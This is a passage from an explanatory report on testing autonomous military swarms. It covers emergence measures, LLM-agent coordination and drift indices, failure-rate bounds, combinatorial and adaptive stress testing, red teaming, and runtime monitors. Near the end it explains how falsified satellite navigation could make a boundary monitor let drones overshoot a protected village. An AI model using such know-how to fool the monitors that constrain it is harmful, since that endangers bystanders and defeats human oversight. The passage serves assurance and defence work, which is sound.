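In US military usage, verifying a model means checking that the program does what its developers intended, and validating it means checking that it represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use. Validation is harder. Common methods are comparing the model with historical battles or test data, or asking experts whether its results look right.

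EINSTein's best-known success of this kind is a simulated attack on troops behind a low bank of earth. The attackers won routinely only when they outnumbered the defenders by about three to one. This agrees with a rule of thumb soldiers have used for generations, and Fredlake and Wang take the agreement as evidence that the model can represent such a fight.

But very different models can produce the same ratio. In one of Lanchester's equations, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, so attackers need a ratio of three to one if each defender is nine times as effective. In another, which multiplies effectiveness by the number itself, they need the same ratio if each defender is three times as effective. If the attackers then acquire drones that halve the defenders' advantage in effectiveness, the ratio they need falls to 2.1 to one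 in the first model and 1.5 to one in the second. Data from the old battles cannot show which is right, because both models fit them.

This problem is especially severe with a new opponent, because the opponent's rules are part of the model. Lauren wrote rules that make the Red agents in his scenario gather before they attack. Even if those rules described the fighters of 1993 perfectly, they would not describe an enemy who fires from a distance and never gathers.

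Comparing simulations with experience exposes some errors. In one set of EINSTein battles, Blue squads that could communicate suffered more casualties than squads that could not. Fredlake and Wang reject this result as untrue of real combat. The simulated squads used their radios to find the enemy and rush into battle, but not to coordinate an attack, because their rules could not represent coordination. The analysts recognised the mistake because armies have long experience with radios. Nobody has comparable experience of swarms fighting each other, so analysts could mistake a similar error for a real finding.

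Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, see this as a general weakness of agent-based models, which can show how a mechanism would produce an outcome but often lack convincing evidence that the same mechanism operates in the real world. Changing one input at a time and recording the effect shows what causes an outcome inside the model, but tests with real machines and people are needed to find out whether the cause works the same way outside it.

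### Behaviour the rules leave out

A simulation can produce only the emergent behaviour its rules permit. CNA's analysts tried to simulate a common manoeuvre in which one team fires at the enemy while another circles round to the flank. The attempt failed because agents fired whenever an enemy was in range and did not take cover when under fire. Agents also had no memory, so if one died going round a street corner, the others kept walking round the same corner. Ilachinski later added memory and a state for taking cover, but a tester who had used only the earlier version would never have seen a flanking attack, however many times she ran it.

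MANA has comparable gaps, with no commanders who can give orders to other agents and no effective way to resupply troops during a battle. The lack of resupply hardly matters in a short fight, but it would matter a great deal for a swarm that has to recharge. If a behaviour never appears in a million runs, that is therefore only weak evidence that the real system won't produce it, unless the model includes whatever the behaviour requires.

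Rules can also permit behaviour that is impossible outside the simulation, such as the box riding in hide-and-seek.

### Exploring without forecasting

Ilachinski replies to these objections that EINSTein is "an exploratory model", so validation matters less. He considers it useful as long as its outcomes are intuitive and more realistic models can use its inputs. Calling it exploratory is reasonable, because showing that something can happen requires much less than estimating how often it will. But intuition is a poor test for a tool meant to reveal emergence, because people using that test would reject true results that surprised them and accept false ones they expected.

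A better safeguard is to check the exploration's findings by other means. Chau and Grieger, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describe an approach in which analysts use a simple model such as MANA to search a wide range of settings quickly, then examine the interesting areas with a more detailed model that is too slow to search the whole range. If the simple model misses a danger, though, analysts may never run the detailed model on the settings where it occurs.

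Some possibilities are easy to check directly. Even a crude simulation of the valley, with inaccurate wind and batteries, would show the whole line halting whenever one aircraft circles, and a single flight of all twelve over the test range could confirm it. The engineers would not need to know how likely an opponent is to use decoys to decide to change the spacing rule.

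## Measuring emergence

An analyst can replay one simulated flight and see the line halt, but nobody can watch 34,300 of them. Analysts could instead use a measure computed from the recordings to find runs in which the group did something its members would not have done separately. Such a measure has to compare the group's behavior with what its members' individual behavior can explain.

Measuring order is not enough to establish emergence. The order parameter *Φ* is 1 both for a flock whose members copy each other's headings and for twelve aircraft that each fly due north by compass and would do so without the others.

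### Subtracting the parts

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, make the comparison by subtracting one set of states from another:

emergent states = *L*(whole) − *L*(sum)

*L*(whole) contains every state the system can reach when its agents interact with each other and their surroundings. *L*(sum) contains the states that result from combining what each agent does by itself. Subtracting *L*(sum) from *L*(whole) leaves the states that required interaction. Kubik proposed the idea in 2003, and Szabo and Teo extended it to agents of different types, agents that move and groups whose membership changes.

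In this example, three of the valley aircraft fly side by side. Each can fly on (F), circle an object (C) or hold back for a neighbour (H). When one circles, any others that are not circling hold at once. An aircraft flying alone never holds.

| Set | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *L*(sum) | FFF, CFF, FCF, FFC, CCF, CFC, FCC, CCC | 8 |
| *L*(whole) | FFF, CHH, HCH, HHC, CCH, CHC, HCC, CCC | 8 |
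| Difference | CHH, HCH, HHC, CCH, CHC, HCC | 6 |

The six remaining states are those in which at least one aircraft waits. The method's main attraction is that nobody had to suspect beforehand that waiting would be important, though the log had to include it. If the log noted only whether each aircraft was circling, HCH and FCF would look the same, the two sets would be identical and their difference would be empty. Similarly, Fromm doubted that formal languages could capture emergence because new entities need new descriptive terms.

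The subtraction also misses interactions that only change how often a state occurs. Suppose two aircraft can each turn left or right at a fork and always copy each other. Without copying, both could still turn left or both turn right, so nothing remains after the subtraction.

The practical obstacle is the number of states. Twelve aircraft with three modes each have 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. If the log also records which of 100 map squares each aircraft is in, there are about 5 × 10²⁹. Szabo and Teo reduce the number with a measure of how much the agents interact, and they tried this on simulated flocks. The result is still a list of states, and someone has to recognise that a series of them is a flock.

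### When a coarse description carries more information

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a different comparison in 2013. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of such measures, a system shows causal emergence if its current state influences its next state more strongly in a coarse description than in a detailed one.

Hoel's measure of this influence, effective information, is in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To calculate it, an engineer imagines putting the system into each of its states equally often and then takes the difference between two uncertainties:

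effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty once the starting state is known

The uncertainty of a set of outcomes with probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. For *n* equally likely outcomes, this is log₂ *n*.

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and each either moves or waits. There are four states: both move (1), only the left robot moves (2), only the right one moves (3), and both wait (4). From states 1, 2 and 3, the next state is equally likely to be any of those three. In state 4 each robot is waiting for the other, so both keep waiting.

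In the detailed description, if the system starts equally often in each of its four states, all four are equally likely at the next step, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the starting state is known, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for three of the states and zero for the fourth, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

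A coarse description has only two states, deadlocked and not deadlocked. Each always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, a gain of 0.19 bits over the detailed description. The coarse description leaves out the random shuffling among states 1 to 3 and keeps the distinction that determines what happens next.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, object that this approach may count transitions the system never makes in practice. It also requires exact knowledge of the detailed transitions, which is rarely available. They point out that with ordinary data, a coarse description can never carry more information about its own future than the detailed one does. The corridor shows where the gain comes from:

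| Share of starts in deadlock | Detailed description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(States 1 to 3 share the other starts equally.)

The two descriptions agree in every row. Hoel's method shows a gain because it compares the detailed figure from the third row with the coarse figure from the fourth. The robots are in deadlock a quarter of the time when the four detailed states are weighted equally, and half the time when the two coarse states are.

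Effective information also depends on how the states are grouped. If the engineer separates state 1 from the other three and starts the system equally often in each state within a group, the effective information is only 0.01 bits. *Quantifying emergent complexity* acknowledges that most groupings describe a system's causal workings poorly. Searching for a good one is laborious, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

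Defenders of causal emergence reply that predicting an outcome is different from explaining its causes. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of a thermostat, whose reading could in theory be predicted from every particle in the room, although a list of particles would poorly explain what causes it. By this reasoning, the relevant test is to put the robots into deadlock and see what happens, however seldom they get there on their own. That test is useful to an engineer who expects an opponent to block the corridor. *Consilience in Causation* adds that causal emergence also appears with other measures of causation, which suggests that it is not a quirk of one formula. However, the paper forms its two coarse states by splitting the model's 16 detailed states in half, without searching for the best grouping. The size of a gain therefore means little unless the engineer also reports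 the interventions and the grouping behind it.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

Rosas and colleagues avoid the choice of interventions by working from recorded data. Their practical criterion for emergence is

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ *I*(*X*ⱼ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *X*ⱼ,ₜ is the state of part *j* at time *t*, such as the position of one aircraft.
- *V*ₜ is a feature of the whole at time *t*, calculated from all the parts, such as the centre of a flock.
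- *V*ₜ₊₁ is the same feature one step later.
- *I*(*A*; *B*) is the mutual information of *A* and *B*, the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.
- Σⱼ is a sum over all the parts.

The first term measures how well the feature predicts its own future. The second adds up how well each part, by itself, predicts the feature's future.

Suppose three drones each carry a lamp. The lamps go on and off at random, except that the number of lit lamps stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. Let *V* record whether the number is even or odd, and let all combinations be equally likely at the start. Then *V* predicts its next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Knowing whether any one lamp is lit doesn't help predict *V*, so the second term is 0 and Ψ is 1. If the number switches between even and odd in one step out of ten, Ψ falls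 to 0.53.

A positive Ψ is enough to show emergence in Rosas and colleagues' sense, which is that *V* predicts more than the parts do separately. The second term counts information once for every part that carries it, so it can overstate what the parts contribute separately but never understate it. If *V* predicts more than this total, the excess must come from information that the parts carry only in combination.

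The same overcounting makes a negative Ψ inconclusive. Suppose the three drones share a heading, north or south with equal probability, that never changes, and *V* records both the heading and whether the number of lit lamps is even. The first term is now 2 bits. Each drone alone reveals the heading, which is 1 bit, so the second term is 3 bits and Ψ is −1. The lamps behave exactly as before, but the formula subtracts the heading three times, which outweighs their contribution to Ψ.

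Rosas and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated flock of ten birds that fly towards the flock's centre, match their neighbours' headings and avoid the nearest bird. They used the flock's centre as *V* and varied how strongly the birds avoided each other:

| Avoidance | Behaviour | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| None or weak | Birds circle a centre that moves slowly | Not positive, because each bird already predicts the centre well |
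| Intermediate | Flocks form and break up, and the centre moves smoothly | Positive |
| Strong | Birds scatter | Not positive, because the centre hardly predicts its own future |

The analyst has to choose the feature *V* and can miss the emergent behaviour by choosing poorly. Rosas and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require choosing a feature, but its full calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows.

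A positive Ψ does not prove that the parts influence each other. A hidden operator could switch the drones' lamps by remote control and keep the number of lit lamps even. The recordings, and therefore Ψ, would be the same as if the drones had influenced each other. Rosas and colleagues list such unobserved influences as an open problem.

A high Ψ also does not mean that a group is hard to predict. With the lamps, Ψ is high because it is certain whether the next number will be even or odd. Rosas and colleagues state that their theory does not fit the usual definitions of weak emergence, which concern behaviour that only a simulation can reveal. An engineer therefore cannot use Ψ to find out whether a shortcut could replace the simulation.

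### The observer's choices

Each of these measures depends on what someone chose to record, group or track. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, conclude that emergence is subjective and depends on what an observer perceives and already knows. Other researchers reply that it becomes objective once everyone agrees on the observer's position.

Vega and Nowzari divide the classification of a robot group into three steps:

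1. Process the observable data, such as the robots' positions over time, into information.
2. Select a few summary figures, which they call markers.
3. Give the group a label if its markers lie within a specified range.

One example is six robots milling, or moving round a circle. The markers are average speed, which must be above zero, and "circliness", which must be zero. Circliness is the difference between the robots' largest and smallest distances from the group's centre, divided by the smallest distance.

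Real robots never form a perfect circle. If their distances from the centre range from 9.5 to 10.5 metres, their circliness is 0.105. An observer would call this milling if the limit were 0.2, but not if it were 0.1. Testers can avoid disagreeing about the label by writing down the markers and limits before the test, although the limits remain a choice.

Observers can agree on the label without knowing how the robots produced the circle. Each robot might be chasing the one ahead or following its own programmed track. Vega and Nowzari report a similar disagreement about a light show in which drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, but biologists and psychologists would object because of how the picture came about.

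The difference matters if a robot breaks down. Robots on programmed tracks would keep moving and leave a gap, while robots that chase each other might close the gap or stop behind the broken one. Recordings of six working robots may not distinguish the two cases, but switching one robot off would.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Researchers can also apply Ψ to programs that have no positions or headings. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied it to groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

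Agents that all react in the same way do badly at this game. If the target is 43 and ten agents each propose 5, the total is 50. If they all then drop to 4, the total is 40, and the group can swing between the two indefinitely. The group can hit the target if seven agents propose 4 and three propose 5, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl ran 200 games with each of three sets of instructions. He took the group's error as *V* and each agent's departure from an equal share of the target as its state. He also measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error:

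| Instructions | Evidence that Ψ is typically above zero | Do three agents together predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | Very strong (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | No clear sign |
| Rules and a personality for each agent | Strong (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | No clear sign |
| As above, and a request to think about what others might do | Moderate (p = 0.02) | Yes |

The evidence from Ψ was weakest for the instructions that produced the clearest coordination, possibly because Ψ overcounts shared information. Riedl found that agents in these groups coordinated by aligning in pairs, and that three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them. Aligned agents carry much of the same information, and the formula subtracts it repeatedly.

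The evidence is also much stronger for the whole set of games than for any one game. When Riedl compared each game with shuffled versions of its own data, only about 3.5 per cent of games were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. A test combining all the games was highly significant because it pooled many weak signs, but a tester who has to judge a single mission cannot pool results in this way.

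Short recordings add to the difficulty, because unrelated quantities seem to share information when there are few observations. Suppose three agents and their group error are each recorded only as high or low. The agents then have eight joint states, and over 20 rounds, chance alone would make them appear to carry roughly a quarter of a bit of information about the error. Riedl corrected for this bias and repeated his tests with several estimators, but acknowledges that such estimates are still difficult.

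The three sets of instructions did not produce significantly different success rates. In a further analysis, groups did better when their agents carried both shared and complementary information, but neither kind alone predicted success. Because that analysis is less direct than a comparison of the three conditions, and all the results come from one game, it would be premature to choose a headquarters planning team by its Ψ.

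### Drift indices

Some proposed indicators of emergence only track whether a system has changed. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes teams of language-model agents whose behaviour gradually deteriorates over many interactions although nobody has altered the model. His Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent requests |
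| Use of tools | 0.25 | Which tools agents call, and in what order |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, and how many messages a handover takes |
| Behavioural limits | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human corrections |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The baseline is a team's first 20 interactions. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts a team as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

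The index does not compare the team with its members, so it cannot measure emergence. It would fall if a lone agent began to write longer answers and use different tools. It could stay near 1 even if a team developed a harmful habit during its first 20 interactions, because the habit would be part of the baseline.

The index may even miss a breakdown in teamwork. If all three coordination measures fell to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold. A real breakdown would probably also cause errors and human corrections and so bring the index below the threshold, but anyone interested in interaction should look at the coordination measures separately.

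Rath reports a task success rate of 50.6 per cent for drifting teams, against 87.3 per cent for stable ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on how he modelled the agents and do not show how often deployed teams drift.

Richard and colleagues suggest that a falling index may indicate a growing risk of unwanted emergent behaviour and could prompt a new review of a military system's approval. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds. A fall in the index would be a reason to investigate whether interaction caused it.

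They also warn against relying only on baselines that update themselves, because these can hide a slow decline. If a team's success rate falls by 1 per cent of its value every week and is compared only with the previous week's rate, no single comparison looks alarming, but after a year the rate has fallen by about 40 per cent. A fixed baseline would reveal the decline, although it would also raise the alarm when the team had adapted for good reasons.

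### Organisation and harm

None of these measures distinguishes useful from harmful behaviour. Drones that gather over a flood zone and a line of aircraft that halts for decoys are both organised, and both could score highly. Richard and colleagues describe the tester's task as showing that desirable emergent behaviour is reliable and undesirable behaviour unlikely. To do this, testers must also judge how each behaviour affects the mission and people nearby.

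A low score does not rule out failure of the whole force either. Vehicles that share a software fault may all fail in the same dust storm without influencing one another. Their states then carry the same information, which lowers Ψ.

The result also depends on the conditions during data collection. In the corridor, the same two robots with the same rules scored anything from 0 to 1 bit, depending on how often they started in deadlock. Recordings from a building where the robots never met would give 0 and would not reveal that they could deadlock. Data from the valley swarm's flights over an empty range would likewise contain no halts to measure.

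## Searching for failures and counting tests

Suppose the valley swarm crosses an empty test range 300 times and reaches the far end every time. If it fails with probability *f* on each flight and the flights are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Engineers set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for *f*:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a system completes 300 flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than this bound, 300 flights without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. When the number of failure-free flights is large, dividing three by that number gives nearly the same bound.

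| Evidence | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 flights, no failures | 9.5% |
| 300 flights, no failures | 1.0% |
| 300 flights, one failure | 1.6% |
| 3,000 flights, no failures | 0.1% |
| 300 flights over ten days, no failures, if all flights on a day succeed or fail together | 26% |

The last row covers flights that are not independent. If the weather on a given day determines the outcome of every flight that day, the engineers have only ten separate pieces of evidence.

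The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If only three of the 300 flights took place in dust, and all three succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate in dust is still 63 per cent. The swarm fails every time against an opponent who staggers ten decoys along the valley, but the 300 flights didn't test for this because they took place over an empty range.

The Department of Defense's guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which people understand a system. It estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and teammates could easily combine into billions or trillions of scenarios. Testers could not practically fly 300 times in each one. Even in simulation, at one second per run, 300 runs of each of a billion scenarios would take one computer about 9,500 years. The guidebook mentions faster simulations that could examine trillions of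 scenarios, but warns that methods with such broad coverage depend on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by inferring how a system will behave between the conditions they tested. They can do this for a wing because they know the physics. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) warn that testers cannot make such inferences about a black-box system. They want testers to understand how a system makes its decisions before measuring its performance.

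### Covering every pair

Testers need far fewer runs if failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. Suppose twenty conditions, such as wind, jamming, darkness and decoys, can each be present or absent, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Combinatorial testing needs only eight tests to cover every pair of these conditions in all four ways: both present, both absent, and each without the other.

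To build the set, a tester leaves every condition out of test 1, then includes each condition in exactly four of the other seven tests, using a different group of four for each condition. Any two groups of four out of seven share at least one test, so every pair of conditions appears together at least once. Because the groups differ, each condition also appears without the other, and both are absent from test 1. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests could cover every pair of up to 35 conditions.

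Four of the twenty columns might look like this:

| Test | Wind | Jamming | Darkness | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes |

The eight tests cover every pair of conditions, but none combines wind, darkness and decoys. If wind drains the batteries, darkness lengthens each inspection and decoys add more inspections, the swarm might run out of time only when it meets all three, so it could pass all eight tests. Covering every group of three takes at least 16 tests, because the tester has to cover all pairs of the other nineteen conditions once with wind and once without it, which takes at least eight tests each time.

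Testing every pair of conditions relies on the assumption that a failure needs only a few conditions together. This is reasonable for many software faults, where one or two unusual inputs make the program run a faulty line of code. But if a failure requires particular settings of ten conditions, eight randomly chosen tests have less than a 1 per cent chance of including that combination. Each pair also needs repeated tests, because a single test can miss a pair that causes trouble on only one flight in ten.

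Interacting agents can violate the premise because a failure may need many agents at once, as with Waymo's backlog in San Francisco, or may depend on timing. In a table with a column for "decoys", ten decoys side by side and ten in a staggered row count as the same condition, although only the staggered row defeats the swarm. Testers have to search through sequences of events to find failures that depend on timing.

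### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that searches for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. A program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns from each run:

1. The simulation starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft approaching each other.
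2. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and the simulator works out what happens next.
3. The run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out.
4. The program calculates a score for the run.
5. It starts again, favouring choices that led to high scores but still trying some that it has rarely used.

The score for a run is

score = Σ log *p*(disturbance) + *R* if the run ends in failure, or − *d* if it does not

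Here *p* is the probability of each disturbance under a model of the surroundings, *R* is a reward for causing a failure and *d* is the run's distance from failure, for example the closest distance between two aircraft. Subtracting *d* lets the program learn from near misses. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. A crash caused by one swerve with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds −6.9 to the score. A crash caused by two ordinary turns, each with a probability of 1 in 10, adds −4.6, so it ranks higher. Without the probability term, the search would return many useless failures, because a car can almost always cause a crash by swerving into oncoming traffic at the last moment.

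The program can test a system without access to its internal workings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that for a complicated aircraft simulator, the program chooses the seeds of the random number generators instead of controlling every disturbance directly.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also searched for situations in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and the reverse:

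| Search | Starting situations | Situations in which the search found a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time as the two-aircraft search, found no near collisions. The search found failures in 18 per cent of situations because it chose the pilots' manoeuvres to produce them, so that figure is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues also report nearly six million random encounters based on the same statistical model of air traffic. In those, a later version of ACAS X allowed a near collision about once in 5,700.

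Timing caused several of the failures. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

Another failure occurred only with three aircraft, so testing every possible pair would not have revealed it. ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level, and the other two fly around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so the vertical distances between them did not change. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

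The results depend on the simulator's assumptions. Its sensors were free of noise, so the search could not find failures that noise causes. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer than in the model. Once the search has found a failure from a given starting point, it looks for more likely versions of that failure instead of different kinds.

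### Two hostile ships

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. The search steered two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. The researchers rewarded it for steering them towards an interception and penalised abrupt turns, to keep the ships' movements plausible.

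They compared three reinforcement-learning methods, known as R-PPO, PPO and SAC, on the same 100 traffic situations. R-PPO, which retains a memory of earlier observations, caused collisions in 68 of them, PPO in 58 and SAC in 54. These are five of the situations they examined in detail:

| Situation | R-PPO | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | collision | none found | collision |
| 77 | none found | none found | collision |
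| 96 | collision | collision | none found |
| 44 | none found | none found | none found |
| 89 | none found | none found | none found |

A tester who used only R-PPO could have concluded that situation 77 was safe, but SAC caused a collision there. Situations 44 and 89 may be safe, or all three methods may have missed a collision.

The number of failures found depends on luck as well as the choice of method. When the researchers trained PPO five times with identical settings, it caused collisions in 58 to 71 situations, depending on the run. Each training run generally took more than five days, so a test team might do only one.

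The study is better evidence about the search methods than about the safety of ships. The researchers had deliberately simplified the collision-avoidance system and knew beforehand that it could not account for several threatening ships at once. The scores also come from the same 100 situations the methods trained on, so they may be higher than they would be in new situations.

### Finding where the outcome changes

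Testers use a stress test to find a failure and a boundary search to find conditions in which a small change alters the outcome. Suppose the swarm gets across in still air but not in a wind of 16 metres per second. A tester tries 8, then 12 if the swarm crosses or 4 if it fails, and keeps halving the range. After five tests, she knows the limit to within half a metre per second.

Repeatedly halving the range works only if the outcome changes once. In the RAND combat model, the winner changes at least three times as Red grows from 120 to 250 troops. A halving search between those strengths would find one change and miss the others. Testers therefore need to spread tests across the whole range before concentrating on any part of it.

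*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes adaptive random testing, which assumes that failures form continuous regions and that successes also cluster. If a test succeeds, nearby tests probably would too, so the method places the next test some distance away. This saves effort when the failing region is broad, but it can miss a narrow band of failures produced by a threshold.

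The guidebook pairs boundary search with outlier search, which uses statistics to flag results far from the rest. If nearly all simulated crossings take between 30 and 34 minutes and one takes 39, the search would flag that one even though the swarm got across. As in the two-stage exploration described earlier, the Department of Defense advises testers to run cheap simulations first and save expensive tests for conditions where the result is uncertain. If the test results differ from the simulated ones, testers should correct the model and repeat the simulations.

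Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, point out that a failure in a simulator may come from the simulator's own errors, while the real system may fail in a scenario that looks safe in simulation. Their method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions. It then chooses scenarios that seem likely to cause failures but differ from those it has already tried. They report that it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. However, in two of their four tasks the target was itself a simulation, so those results do not show how well the method corrects for differences between a simulator and a real machine.

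A tester who concentrates on boundaries or likely failures can't put those tests into the zero-failure calculation, because she chose them for being difficult.

### Human and automated opponents

In adversarial testing, an opponent tries to make the system fail. The opponent may be a red team (a group of people who play the enemy) or a program, like the trained blockers and Go attackers described earlier. A program can make millions of attempts, but only within its simulator. A red team on a test range can hang a sheet over a road sign or bribe a guard, but may get only a few dozen attempts.

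The Department of Defense recommends repeated adversarial tests and wants red teams to keep testing a system after it enters service. In its guidebook, the department acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may be wrong and that repeated attacks wear out equipment. The guidebook also describes failure path testing, in which testers supply invalid data, cut network connections or exhaust the computer's memory. They then check whether the system recovers or at least fails predictably and safely.

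Because opponents keep looking for new attacks, Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can develop a way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter the attack. Suppose an opponent needs 30 days to find a weakness and starts looking for another as soon as the owners repair the last one. If repairs take 10 days, the system is exposed for 10 days out of every 40, or 25 per cent of the time. If repairs take 45 days, it is exposed for 60 per cent of the time. Two systems that resist the same attacks today could therefore be exposed for very different lengths of time over a year.

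Porter and colleagues also call for places to test different autonomous systems and people together, in simulation and in regular live exercises. An opponent who attacks one system at a time may never create the conditions in which several fail together.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds a failure in a simulator shows that the failure can happen in that simulator, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when their search returned no near collision, either none was possible from that starting point or the search had missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that stress testing gives no guarantees about performance because it may not examine every scenario.

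The 300 independent flights gave a bound on the failure rate because each had the same chance of revealing a failure, and the engineers knew how they had sampled the conditions. Running a search that learns from its own results for longer does not by itself produce a bound, because the search spends most of its runs in a few regions, and even a million runs may leave most conditions untested. The eight combinatorial tests support a definite conclusion because their coverage is known. If they all succeed, no pair of conditions always causes a failure.

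When a search finds no faults, what testers can conclude depends on how likely the search was to find one. They can estimate this detection rate by planting faults in the system and counting how many the search finds. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has a serious fault. If a search that would find such a fault 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9 per cent. If the search would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 per cent.

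The estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones. A search that finds every planted fault in the swarm's response to wind may still miss failures caused by the staggered decoys.

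## Limiting behaviour and arguing that a system is fit for use

Because a search for failures can miss some, engineers can also pick a few outcomes that must never happen and build the system so that it can't produce them. If *H* is the set of these outcomes, the engineers must show that *Y* = *F*(*p*, *q*, *t*, *a*, *c*) stays out of *H* for every opponent, terrain and sequence of chance events that meets their stated conditions. They don't have to predict which of the remaining outcomes will occur.

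US policy on autonomous weapons relies partly on limiting their behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) governs their design, testing and use. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, says the directive ensures that these weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area and allow for termination.

### Stopping before a line

Suppose that a village lies beside the valley, and no aircraft may cross a line in front of it. Each aircraft carries a monitor, a small program that can override the policy and brake the aircraft to a hover. The monitor has to brake while the measured distance to the line is still at least

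*D* = *e* + *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *e* is the largest error in the measured distance, *v* the speed towards the line over the ground, *τ* the delay before braking starts and *b* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with an error of 5 metres, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, *D* is 5 + 10 + 50 = 65 metres.

A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises the ground speed to 30, and *D* roughly doubles to 132.5 metres. If the monitor used airspeed by mistake, it would still brake at 65 metres, and the aircraft would stop about 60 metres past the line. An opponent could also falsify the satellite navigation signal so that the aircraft seems 200 metres further from the line than it is. The aircraft would then stop almost 200 metres past the line in still air, even though the monitor's calculation was correct.

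A fixed-wing aircraft cannot brake to a hover, so it has to turn away. At 20 metres per second, with the same acceleration sideways, its turn has a radius of *v*²/*b* = 100 metres.

Much can still go wrong inside the permitted area. The aircraft can use up their batteries on decoys, collide with each other, or fall on a farmer. If they were armed, they could attack the wrong truck. A smaller permitted area would protect more people, but it might exclude the ground where the launchers are.

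### Runtime assurance

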